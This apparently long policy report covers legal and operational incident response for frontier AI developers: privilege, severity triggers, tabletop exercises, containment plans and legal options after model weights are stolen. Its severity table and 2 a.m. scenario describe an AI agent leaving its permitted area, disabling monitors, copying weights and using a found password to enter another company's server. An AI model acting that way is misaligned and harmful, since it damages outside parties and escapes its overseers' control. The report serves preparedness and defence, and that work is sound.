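The federal document doesn't address legal privilege, which can keep some of an investigation's findings out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because of actual or expected litigation. National Law Review's *Court Decision Provides Guidance on Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) discusses a case in which shareholders of FirstEnergy, an electricity company, sought records of an investigation by its outside lawyers into its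 part in an alleged bribery scheme. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that both protections applied because the company had commissioned the investigation to assess its legal exposure, even though it also used the results for business decisions.

A developer can't rely on that ruling for everything it writes after an incident. If it produces an after-action report every time because federal guidance recommends one, it will struggle to argue that it wrote a particular report to get legal advice. The Sixth Circuit's decisions also don't bind courts in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters. Congress generally maintains that these privileges do not limit what it can demand, according to Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026).

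The developer's engineers could write a factual timeline to guide repairs and to share, while its lawyers separately assess who might be liable. The developer would lose little by giving up privilege for the timeline, because privilege covers communications with lawyers and does not make the underlying facts secret. The developer should leave the lawyers' assessment out of what it sends to victims, because a breached company is a potential plaintiff and sending it the assessment could end the privilege.

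Sharing transcripts can also expose confidential information. The test machines in Anthropic's incidents had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A full transcript could reveal another victim's passwords or the partner's test questions, which a contract may require Anthropic to keep secret. But the breached company may need the same transcript to find out what the agent changed. A developer can avoid negotiating disclosure during the emergency if its contracts with evaluators and cloud providers already allow it to share incident evidence with affected parties. Participants in the federal workshop also called for stronger contract terms on notification and vendors' duties.

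These questions matter partly because voluntary guidance can influence lawsuits. A lawyer whose firm advises companies, writing in National Law Review, expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. No court is obliged to adopt that benchmark. But members of an industry consortium run by NIST gave feedback on the document, which would make it harder for a large developer to argue later that the practices were unrealistic.

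### Triggers, roles and restrictions

A developer still has to turn the practices into a plan that a tired engineer can follow. It needs triggers that the person on duty can check quickly. "Suspicious agent behaviour" invites a debate, while "a connection to any address outside the approved list" does not. Each trigger should lead to a severity level, and each level should determine who acts and how soon. A small set of levels could look like this:

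| Severity | Trigger | First action by the duty engineer | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent has entered an outside system, copied model weights or disabled a monitor | Stop the run, pause similar agents, save the evidence | Incident commander, within 10 minutes |
| 2 | An agent has left its permitted area but has not reached an outside system | Stop the run and save the evidence | Incident commander, within an hour |
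| 3 | A control blocked an attempt to leave the permitted area | Save the record and check similar runs | Head of the testing team, next working day |

The incident commander is the one person who directs the response and settles disagreements between teams. The commander should not also search logs, since someone has to keep track of the whole situation. A named deputy needs the same powers and system access. The duty roster lists who holds each role at every hour and should include a lawyer who can say which proposed steps need a customer's consent or a court order.

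If customers are already using the model, the commander also needs measures short of switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues list five deployment corrections, but each can break a different promise to customers. A blocked customer may have paid for a year's access, and a cap on queries may fall below the volume the developer guaranteed. Turning off the tools that let the model act as an agent could disable a product that a customer built on them. A ban on financial trading, for example, might prohibit a use the developer approved when it signed the contract. A full shutdown affects every customer, including emergency services with no substitute ready.

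The emergency clause in customer contracts should therefore cover all five. Otherwise, the company's lawyers may be unable to approve a technically suitable option on the night the commander needs it. Restricting an internal training run or test rarely causes this problem, because no customer depends on it.

### A severity-one alert at 2 a.m.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a monitor pages the duty engineer at a frontier developer. An agent in an internal test has found a password and used it to log in to another company's server. This is a severity-one trigger, so the plan lets her act without asking anyone. By 2:05 she has stopped the run, paused similar agents and saved copies of their machines. The developer controls those machines, so it needs no outsider's consent. The plan forbids her from logging in to the other company's server to see what the agent did, because she would also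 be entering it without permission.

At 2:10 she finds that customers are using a model from the same family, and that its tools would let it do the same thing. Restricting that model would interrupt their work, so the plan reserves the decision for the incident commander. He doesn't answer, so at 2:20 the roster passes the decision to his deputy, who doesn't answer either.

At 2:30 the engineer receives part of the commander's authority, so that the model does not keep running just because two people are asleep. She may turn off the model's agent tools for up to eight hours for everyone except safety-critical customers whom the company has approved in advance. She may not delete the model, restart the test or speak to the press. The time limit reduces the harm from a mistake, since the restriction ends unless a senior person renews it. The company must have granted her this power in writing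 before that night.

Even with a deputy on the roster, an alert may reach nobody. If the commander and the deputy each answer nine night calls out of ten, and their missed calls are unrelated, both will miss about one alert in a hundred. Both are more likely to miss an alert if they are on the same flight, or if an intruder has disabled the company's messaging system. The roster therefore needs a second means of contact that doesn't depend on the company's network.

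While the engineer waits 20 minutes, agents would take another 50 to 70 actions at the average pace of the roughly 17,600 in Hugging Face's July summary. A developer that considers this too risky can give her the power immediately, but customers would then face more unnecessary interruptions.

The plan also has to reflect who can shut off access to the model. If a cloud company sells access on its own platform, the engineer may be able to stop only the developer's own service. She then needs the cloud company's emergency contact and a contract that requires its staff to act on her request.

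Once the commander wakes, he can extend the restriction, choose a milder one or lift it. The lawyer on duty can send the first notice to the owner of the breached server while engineers work out whether the agent acted on its own or followed an attacker's instruction. The internal test stays off until senior leaders approve a restart.

### What the companies have published

Outsiders have few ways to tell whether frontier developers have plans like this. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organization that promotes safety practices for frontier AI, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI against six priority practices from its own standard, using only public material. Among other things, it asked whether each company had a containment plan for a model that tries to escape human control. Inc. Russia reports that Guidelight defines such a plan as a protocol, written in advance,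 that specifies which permissions the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to switch it off completely.

Guidelight found little public evidence that the companies had containment protocols ready for an emergency. OpenAI received the highest mark, 3 out of 5, while Anthropic and Meta received the lowest. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), OpenAI earned its mark because it had repeatedly paused work after security incidents and had described steps it would take before restarting, though it had published no formal plan for future cases. Its handling of the Hugging Face breach helped its score. The marks are a poor guide to which developer is best prepared, because a company with a good confidential plan and no public emergency would have had less to show.

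The companies disclosed little more in their replies. OpenAI said it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing work, limiting deployment or taking a model offline, and has used that process. Google said the assessment did not reflect all of its safety measures but did not answer when asked whether it has an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it has one and pointed to its system for assessing risks.

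Companies have a legal reason not to publish their full response plans. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, says that very specific public commitments can lead to false-advertising claims if a company fails to keep them. A developer that promised to shut down any escaped model within ten minutes could face such a claim if it took twenty. California now requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a general description can omit who has the authority to act outside working hours. The federal practices already recommend outside auditors for controls and incident detection. Those auditors could also read the confidential plan and try calling the people on its roster to confirm who has that authority, without the company having to publish every deadline.

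## How to design a tabletop exercise that finds legal obstacles

A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find out whether the law lets people do what an incident response plan expects of them. Phoning the people on the duty roster shows only whether they answer. In the exercise, the people who would handle a crisis talk through a scripted scenario without touching live systems, while someone writes down what they decide. The US government ran two such exercises with AI companies in 2024, mainly to improve information sharing.

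### The federal exercises of 2024

The first exercise took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts for four hours to work through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. The companies it named included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Palantir. The FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. Of the five developers whose public plans Guidelight later assessed, CISA named only OpenAI, though its list ended with "other leading technology firms".

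Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, hosted the second exercise. The players, who included companies building AI into critical infrastructure, tested a draft playbook for jointly handling AI incidents. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, according to CISA.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives: to explore opportunities to share information, examine how companies respond to an incident that unfolds in stages, find weaknesses in response plans, and assess what government, industry and foreign participants need in order to work together. None of them covers who has the legal authority to take a particular step, although the FBI and the Justice Department took part and could have helped answer that question.

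The first exercise also covered a fairly narrow type of incident. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, it dealt with events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its data, and that disrupt the system's behaviour. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital would probably fall outside that definition, because the model would still be working normally.

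CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on January 14, 2025. It explains how companies can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, and what CISA may do with that information. Every action in the playbook is voluntary, and existing legal obligations still apply. It can't release a developer from a promise of confidentiality to a customer, for example. A developer that wants to discover such limits in advance needs to run its own exercise.

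Exercises about legal powers exist in other fields. *Strategic Emergency Response in Nontraditional Crisis Situations* (2025), a training course from the US research organization CNA, examines how legal authorities and cooperation between organizations fit together in unusual emergencies. One of its exercises is about delivering free COVID-19 tests to every American home.

### Building the exercise

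The designer should start with a decision that the company would have to make quickly, such as whether to cut off a large customer whose accounts criminals are using. If the exercise starts with a topic instead, such as "a cyberattack", the players can discuss it without deciding anything. A single decision also keeps the exercise short. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes 60-minute role-plays run by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while people are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

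That scenario involves no attacker, and neither did 95 percent of the 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 that In-Q-Tel analysed. The figure predates today's agents and is probably a poor guide to what a frontier developer will face now, but it is still a reason to rehearse malfunctions as well as attacks.

The next step is to write the scenario. Suppose a payroll-software company gives its clients access to a frontier developer's model. At 5:00 p.m. on a Friday, the developer's monitor flags six accounts under the payroll company's contract that are being used to write code to break into hospital scheduling systems. The developer could close the accounts immediately or watch them for an hour to learn which hospitals are in danger. Brennen calls this choice "surveillance vs. interdiction" and includes it among nine topics an AI incident policy should address.

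The players must be people who hold the relevant powers in real life. For this scenario, they would include the incident commander, the engineer on duty, a lawyer, and the manager responsible for the payroll company's contract. The developer should also invite someone from the cloud company that hosts the model and, if possible, an FBI agent. A colleague playing the FBI agent would be guessing what the FBI can do. If outsiders can't attend, the designer can phone them beforehand with the questions the scenario is likely to raise.

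The designer then writes the injects, which are new information that players receive at fixed times and that forces further decisions. At 5:40 the attackers return through new accounts under the same payroll contract, so closing accounts one at a time no longer works. At 6:30 an engineer notices that one of the attackers' prompts contains the address and password of a server holding stolen patient files. At 7:15 a hospital starts diverting ambulances because its scheduling system has failed.

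A recorder notes each action the players propose and when they propose it. The notes include rejected actions, because a team may reject a useful step after wrongly assuming that the lawyers would never allow it. The recorder also asks the players to write the message or order that would carry out each decision. A player who says "we'd tell the cloud company to cut them off" may find when writing the email that nobody has the address.

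Within a week, the designer turns the notes into an after-action report. It should give each obstacle an owner, a deadline and a description of what would count as fixing it. Once the deadlines have passed, other staff can play the same scenario to check whether the fixes work.

### The legal decision log

A lawyer can turn an ordinary tabletop into a legal test by keeping a log alongside the recorder's notes. For every action that a player proposes, the lawyer writes down who may do it, under what rule, with whose consent, and how long that consent takes. A log for the payroll scenario might look like this, with invented contract terms and times:

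| Proposed action | Who may do it | Rule | Consent needed | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the six accounts | Duty engineer | Acceptable-use clause in the payroll company's contract | None | None |
| Cut off the whole payroll company | Incident commander | The same contract, which requires 24 hours' notice | The payroll company must waive the notice | Unknown on a Friday night |
| Warn the hospitals, naming the payroll company | Duty lawyer | Confidentiality clause with no exception for emergencies | The payroll company | Hours, if anyone answers |
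| Give the attackers' prompts to the FBI | Duty lawyer | Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, if it covers this service | A judge must issue a warrant, unless lives are in danger | A day or more; minutes in an emergency |
| Delete the patient files from the attackers' server | Nobody at the developer | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The server's hosting company may agree to suspend it instead | Unknown until someone asks |

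The last column is most useful when the players compare it with the scenario's clock. If the commander gives notice to the payroll company at 5:40 on Friday, he can't cut it off until 5:40 on Saturday, more than 22 hours after the hospital starts turning ambulances away. The developer has the right to end the customer's access but can't exercise it that evening. Without the log, the players might record "suspend the customer" as a success.

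New facts can also change an entry. At 6:30 the lawyer might say that the FBI needs a warrant for the prompts. After 7:15, patients may be in danger, and the Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose messages to the government if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury requires disclosure. The lawyer should therefore write the time next to each answer and note which fact would change the answer, so that the team knows what to look for in a real emergency.

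An entry of "unknown" is useful as long as the lawyer doesn't replace it with a guess, because someone can call the hosting company the following week and ask how it handles an urgent request on a Friday night. The developer can fix the notice period and the confidentiality clause with one contract amendment, and can agree with the FBI in advance on whom to call and what the first message should contain. It can't authorize itself to enter the attackers' server, so for that row it can only establish a reliable contact at the hosting company and a rule that engineers must not use the password.

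The same log would work for stolen model weights, though more of the rows would probably end with "nobody at the developer".

### A test outside AI: Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran in 2019 to prepare for a flu pandemic. It is a good test of whether an exercise can find legal obstacles, because a real pandemic followed within months. The largest exercise, from August 13 to 16, was a functional exercise, in which participants carry out their crisis roles instead of only discussing them. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organizations. In the scenario, a new bird flu spreads from person to person around the world.

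HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) goes through the government's powers one law or directive at a time, much like a decision log, although HHS did not use one. In an earlier 90-minute tabletop, senior officials had agreed that HHS would lead the response to a pandemic, but in the August exercise participants still did not know whether their instructions would come from HHS or from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A 2016 presidential directive allowed HHS to lead but gave it no way to assign work to other agencies or pay for that work, and a 2003 directive put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge. The senior officials may have missed these problems because a discussion about who leads doesn't require anyone to issue an order.

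Funding was another obstacle. FEMA's disaster fund becomes available only after a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The Act's definition of a "major disaster" does not mention pandemics. Its definition of an "emergency" is broader, but presidents had declared one for a disease only for the West Nile virus, in New York and New Jersey in 2000. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately, and that extra money from Congress could take over two months to arrive. Participants were also unsure how the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies supply critical goods.

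The exercise also exposed a smaller obstacle that would have been easy to miss in a discussion. Illinois and Chicago asked to spend existing federal grants on the response. Federal officials verbally agreed to lift the grant restrictions for 30 days but never confirmed this in writing, and the state and city could not have spent the money on the response without written approval. Colorado asked for similar guidance and got no answer. HHS recommended that future grant agreements include terms for emergency changes. A developer might similarly add an emergency clause to a customer contract.

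Very little of this was fixed in time. The letter introducing the report is dated December 9, 2019, nearly four months after the exercise ended. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of the COVID-19 outbreak three weeks later, on December 30, according to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Biodefense* (2021) that both HHS and FEMA said they had not been able to act on the findings before they had to respond to COVID-19.

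Agencies cleared up some of the confusion over leadership during the pandemic. On March 13, 2020, they issued an adapted response plan with separate options for HHS and FEMA to lead. The same day, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, a step the HHS report had considered unlikely.

HuffPost, citing the New York Times, wrote that the Trump administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons. That seems right, but some lessons needed much more time than others. Nobody could have obtained $10 billion from Congress and built new vaccine factories by December. But a government lawyer could probably have written a memo on whether the Stafford Act's "emergency" covered a pandemic, and officials could have prepared a signed form for releasing grant money. The lesson for a developer is to start the quick legal fixes in the week after the exercise,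 without waiting for the report.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

Crimson Contagion shows that an exercise can find real obstacles, but it is harder to show that exercises improve how organizations perform in a later crisis. GAO counted 74 federal interagency exercises for biological emergencies from 2009 to 2019. It analysed 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, and found 155 problems that affected more than one department. Just over two-thirds concerned coordinating the response or managing information. Similar problems appeared throughout the decade and again in the early response to COVID-19.

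The study can't establish that exercises don't work. GAO selected the reports by judgment and warns that the results do not generalize to other exercises. It also had no comparison group of agencies that had skipped the exercises, and those agencies might have done even worse. Homeland Security officials told GAO that they had used lessons from exercises on anthrax attacks, as well as from the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, when they revised the government's main plan for biological emergencies in 2017.

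Serious emergencies are too rare and too varied for a stronger study, which would randomly assign similar organizations to hold exercises or not and compare how they handled the same kind of emergency. A developer could more easily repeat the payroll scenario six months later with different players and count the necessary actions that still take longer than the scenario allows. The count would show whether the company had removed the obstacles, though its staff might still make poor decisions under real pressure.

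GAO's report also suggests why the same problems kept recurring. For 32 of the 74 exercises, GAO could not obtain details such as who had taken part. Some agencies had never written a report, and others could not find one. The departments did not routinely review results together for repeated problems and their causes. A frontier developer has fewer organizations to coordinate, but it could easily make the same mistake if its security, legal and policy teams each keep their own exercise notes.

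### Scripts, absent executives and lawsuits

A scripted scenario can miss obstacles its author didn't think of. The payroll scenario, for example, has a notice period in the contract because someone put it there. A real contract would be a better test, since the designer may not know everything in it. Real incidents also make good scripts. A developer could replay the four days between Hugging Face's public disclosure and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible, with its own staff in OpenAI's place, to see how quickly they trace the incident to their own agents.

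Outsiders could also write the scenarios. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which a public authority keeps a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps between the plans. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

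The registry would help players in a company's own exercise, who can otherwise only guess how outsiders would respond. Mengesha argues that without something like it, organizations may hold their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis, or make decisions without understanding each other's reasoning. But the proposed filings cover triggers, actions and resources and don't mention legal authority. A cloud company could promise to suspend a server within an hour, then discover during the emergency that its contract forbids it. Adding the four columns of the decision log to each filing would make that less likely. The bonds would make this addition more urgent, because a company could lose money for not taking an action it had no right to take.

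A more ordinary problem is that senior executives are busy and may not attend, or may leave after an hour. It is useful to learn that a deputy would "have to check with the chief executive", but the exercise stops there unless someone can give the answer. The designer can require any executive who will be absent to sign a temporary delegation of their powers to the person attending. If the company's lawyers say that a particular power can't be delegated, the designer has found a legal obstacle before the exercise begins.

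Companies may also worry that a written list of weaknesses will help someone sue them. A confidentiality marking may not keep such a list private. The Crimson Contagion report was marked for people who needed to know, with instructions to lock away unattended copies. HHS released all 73 pages in September 2020, after a member of the public requested the report in May under the Freedom of Information Act. That Act covers federal agencies, so nobody can use it to demand a private developer's own files. It does apply to a copy that the developer gave to an agency, although it has an exemption for confidential business information.

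Lawsuits are the greater risk, because a plaintiff can usually demand relevant documents from the company itself. Attorney-client privilege may protect the lawyer's entries in the decision log, but work-product protection probably won't, since most exercises happen before anyone expects a lawsuit. Federal evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but they don't protect a repair list written before the injury. The lawyer's analysis belongs in a separate document, as it does after a real incident. The developer can then write the repair list in neutral terms, such as "add an emergency exception to the confidentiality clause by March 1".

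The most damaging document would probably be a repair list showing that a March 1 deadline passed with nothing fixed. A company can reduce that risk by testing one or two decisions at a time, so that it finds no more obstacles than it can fix. Holding no exercises would avoid creating the list, but the federal practices of October 2026 recommend regular drills, and a plaintiff could ask why the company never held one.

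## Stolen model weights: what the developer may lawfully do

In a hypothetical theft, a California developer's security team discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday that someone has used an employee's account to copy the weights of the developer's best model, a one-terabyte file, to a rented server at an American cloud company. At 9 p.m. the thief begins copying the file to a server in another country. On Sunday afternoon, a link to the weights appears on a public file-sharing network.

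A terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours to send at one gigabit per second, so until shortly after 11 p.m. on Friday, the only complete stolen copy is on hardware belonging to an American company that has no interest in keeping it. After that, the developer needs help from people who are harder to find and may not want to help.

### On the developer's own network

The developer can cut the connection, isolate its storage system and cancel the account's credentials without anyone's permission. The Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) also describes the option of leaving an intruder connected for a while to learn where the attack comes from and how far it has spread. That makes little sense while the weights are being copied out, but it might be worthwhile afterwards if the intruder is still looking through less valuable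 files.

As they save evidence, engineers should write down every outside server that received data. The cloud server's address is the most urgent to record, because the cloud company, the FBI and a judge will all ask for it. The Department of Justice also advises victims to record who worked on the incident, for how long and at roughly what hourly rate. These records can help a company sue under the CFAA, which usually requires it to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

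The employee whose account copied the weights may be the thief, or someone may have stolen his password. The developer can suspend his access at once and put him on paid leave while it investigates. It can demand the company's laptop back, but it can't search his personal phone or his home without his consent. In some European countries, it may also have to consult a works council before disciplining him. Early messages to outsiders should refer to the account without naming him, because a false accusation could be defamatory.

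Monitoring the network more closely needs a legal basis too, because the federal Wiretap Act restricts intercepting communications even on a company's own systems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to monitor their networks for security purposes, but it lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later for a short period (Stener, 2026, *Delegating Hacking Back*). It was due for renewal again in 2026. The Department of Justice recommends getting user consent through log-in notices and written acknowledgements, which remain useful if the statute lapses again.

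Developers may lawfully use decoys within their own systems, according to Aspen Digital, which sorts eight such tactics by legality. A developer might, for example, leave a worthless file with a tempting name beside the real weights and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. Aspen Digital takes the same view of "dye packets", which automatically encrypt data when an intruder removes it. For weights, encryption would be more useful than an alarm, because a thief could not run them without the key.

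### Beacons that report from the thief's machine

A beacon is code hidden in a file that contacts the file's owner after someone opens the file elsewhere. It might send back the machine's internet address and approximate location. In the hypothetical theft, a beacon could alert the developer to the foreign server as soon as the thief loaded the model there.

A digital tripwire that reports after a theft is legally risky because it sends the report from a computer the developer has no permission to use. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) considers tripwires lawful on the defender's own network but warns that one that keeps reporting after the theft could violate the CFAA. Tools that record the thief's keystrokes or screen might also violate wiretap laws. Aspen Digital rates beacons "likely impermissible" without government involvement.

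A developer would have a reasonable defence. The thief carried the file to the other machine, and the developer sent that machine no commands afterwards, so arguably the developer neither accessed it nor transmitted anything to it. A prosecutor would reply that the developer wrote the code to run on a stranger's computer and send back information. Berengaut and Austin wrote in *Litigation Options For Post-Cyberattack 'Active Defense'* (2018) that no court had yet ruled on whether the CFAA prohibits such self-help measures. Eight years later, Stener reports that federal prosecutors have never brought a case over hacking back. A lawyer therefore can't tell the developer that a beacon is safe, or that it is certainly a crime.

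Beacons also work poorly in weight files. Newer file formats hold little besides the weights, which are just numbers, so opening a file runs no hidden program. An older format built on the programming language Python can run code when someone loads it, but a competent thief would check for that or load the file offline. A developer could instead mark each internal copy by making a different set of tiny changes to its weights. If a copy later appears in public, the developer can tell which one leaked. This kind of mark sends no data and doesn't access anyone's computer, so it avoids the problem under the CFAA.

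### The copy at the American cloud company

The cloud company can do most of what the developer can't. It owns the hardware, and its terms of service almost certainly let it suspend a customer for storing stolen files. The Department of Justice strongly recommends that victims immediately tell law enforcement where stolen data has gone, and says they may also contact the administrator of the network that holds it.

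The developer should ask the cloud company to disconnect the server and save a copy of its disk. Deletion can wait, because a disconnected server can't send the file abroad at 9 p.m., and the disk may show who rented the server and whether another copy of the file exists. The developer should also ask the company not to alert the customer, because some hosting companies routinely forward complaints to their customers, which would warn the thief.

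A night-shift employee at the cloud company has reason to hesitate when a stranger claims to own a file and wants a paying customer cut off. The developer can send a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, so that the cloud company can check for a match without receiving the weights. It can also offer to cover the cloud company's losses if the claim proves wrong. If the developer already has a contact there and agreed terms, all this could take under an hour, while a message sent to a general abuse address over the weekend might wait until Monday.

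The Stored Communications Act limits what the cloud company can tell the developer. It generally bars a public cloud provider from giving a customer's stored content to a private party, even in response to a civil subpoena. The provider may share other records, such as the customer's name and payment details, if its own privacy promises permit that. The developer might therefore learn on Friday night who rented the server without seeing what else is on it. Investigators with a warrant could get both the customer's records and the server's contents.

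### Why the developer may not delete its own file

Suppose nobody at the cloud company answers, and at 8:40 p.m. an engineer at the developer finds the password to the thief's server in the developer's logs. She could log in and delete the weights before the thief starts copying them abroad.

Entering the computer that holds the stolen weights would probably be a federal crime, because owning a file doesn't give the developer the permission that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. Deleting the file could be a further violation. *Shot in the Dark* (Parker 2022) explains that the Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. A good motive would probably not help, because Aspen Digital reads the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* to mean that the purpose of the access is irrelevant.

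Some scholars disagree. Old common-law rules sometimes let the victim of a physical theft take limited, peaceful steps to recover the property. Aspen Digital cites an argument that courts should read the CFAA narrowly enough to permit something similar online, but no court appears to have accepted it. Since prosecutors have never charged a company for hacking back, the engineer's chance of prison may be low, but few companies would ask an employee to risk becoming the test case.

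The developer is much more likely to be sued by an innocent third party than by the thief, who Parker says would need "serious chutzpah" to sue. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked. The server a thief uses could be one that a dental practice rents for its appointment system, and the practice could sue if the engineer damaged it.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that viewing a public website probably doesn't count as access without authorization. So if the thief has left the folder open to the whole internet, the engineer could probably look at it to confirm that the weights are there, but deleting them would still count as damage.

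### Should victims be allowed to hack back?

Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, when it had 18 co-sponsors. It never got past committee. The bill would have given victims a defence to CFAA charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt continuing intrusions or study the attacker's methods. According to Berengaut and Austin, the bill would also have covered beacons and retrieving or destroying stolen files. Victims would have had to notify an FBI task force and wait for it to acknowledge the message, but they wouldn't have needed its approval.

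Even this bill might not have protected the engineer. According to Stener, it defined an attacker as the source of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion", and the thief had probably left the developer's network by 8:40 p.m. The bill also gave no protection from civil lawsuits, so the dental practice could still have sued.

Supporters of such a law argue that victims can't rely on the police to act in time. In 2024 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that even if all of the bureau's cyber agents and analysts worked only on China, Chinese-backed hackers would outnumber them by at least 50 to 1. Supporters also hope that the prospect of a counterattack would deter some thieves. A few companies clearly have the skill to counterattack. In 2020 Microsoft, acting under a court order, moved against TrickBot, a network of more than a million hijacked computers. Parker reports that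 Microsoft disabled 94 percent of the network's servers within a week.

Opponents worry first that a company will hit the wrong machine. The bill limited the new right to "qualified defenders" but, as Stener points out, never defined them, so a company with no expertise could have claimed the title. A counterattack can also spoil a police investigation by alerting the suspect. Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, has warned that hacking back could start wars. Retaliation is also a concern, and a private company wouldn't have the protection the FBI had. Raghavan and colleagues describe how Chinese hackers attacked the FBI and its partners during an operation against the Flax Typhoon group, but stopped when they realized whom they were attacking.

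Parker discusses a proposal to make anyone who hacks back pay for all damage to third parties, regardless of fault. This would compensate the dental practice and make companies more careful about identifying their target, but it would do little about a dispute between governments.

For stolen weights, the case for loosening the rule against hacking back is weaker than it looks. Hacking back would be least dangerous on an American cloud server, but the cloud company can disconnect that server more safely and probably faster. The developer would need to break in mainly when a host refuses to cooperate. Such hosts are often abroad, where a foreign government is more likely to be protecting the thief or to be the thief. Even after deleting a copy, the developer wouldn't know whether others remained.

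Stener proposes that the government license specialist contractors to hack back for victims under the supervision of the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. She argues that this needs no new law because the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement could cover the contractors, and she cites two recent district court decisions. Licensing would address the problem of unskilled companies hacking back. Parker also wants federal agencies to approve each operation separately, and warns that deputizing companies could implicate US obligations under international law. US permission would also be no defence in the country where the server is located.

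In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. But according to Raghavan and colleagues, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration isn't asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

### Trade-secret seizure

While the engineers try to reach the cloud company, a lawyer can prepare to go to court. Federal rules treat the district courts as always open for filings, so a lawyer who can reach a judge may get an emergency order signed at 10 p.m. on a Friday. The lawyer would ask for an ex parte order, which the judge grants before hearing the other side, because a thief who was warned would move the file.

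The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 includes a remedy that sounds ideal. It lets a judge order officers to seize property, without warning, to stop a trade secret from spreading. Weights that a company has kept confidential should qualify as a trade secret, though a defendant may argue that poor security shows the company didn't take reasonable measures to protect them. The U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section sets out eight findings the judge must make, and the Friday theft meets only some of them:

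| What the judge must find | Could the developer show it on Friday night? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary order would fail because its target would evade it | Yes for the thief, but the cloud company would probably obey |
| Immediate and irreparable injury without the seizure | Yes, since the file could be abroad within hours |
| The harm of refusing outweighs the harm to the target, and substantially outweighs any harm to third parties | Depends on whether other customers share the machine |
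| The target probably took a trade secret by improper means, or conspired to | Probably for the thief, but not for the cloud company |
| The target actually possesses the secret and the property | Doubtful, because the thief only rents the machine |
| A reasonably particular description of the item and, if possible, its location | Yes, with the server's address and the file's hash |
| The target or its associates would hide or destroy the item if warned | Yes for the thief |
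| The applicant hasn't publicized the request | Yes, if the press office has stayed silent |

The remedy works better for stolen weights on an employee's laptop than for weights on a cloud server. The statute is written for cases where the wrongdoer has the hardware, but when a thief stores the weights on a cloud server, the cloud company has it.

A seizure is also slow to carry out, and the statute sets no deadline for the judge to decide the original request. A federal officer must perform the seizure, and the developer's staff may not take part, though the court can let an independent technical expert help. The court must hold a hearing within seven days of the order unless those affected agree to another date. The developer must post security against wrongful seizure and can owe damages if the seizure proves wrongful or excessive.

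Courts have used this power sparingly. Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) explains that most judges who received early requests thought an ordinary temporary restraining order would be enough. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) advises applicants to stress a defendant's computer skills, since a skilled defendant can hide or spread the evidence quickly. That advice would help the developer if it learned that the employee had stolen the weights and kept a copy on a drive at home.

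### Restraining orders and the Microsoft cases

An ordinary temporary restraining order is easier to get. To get one without notice to the other side, the developer must submit specific facts under oath clearly showing that it will suffer irreparable harm before the other side can be heard, and its lawyer must explain in writing why the court shouldn't require notice. The judge will also consider whether the developer is likely to win its case. An order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension.

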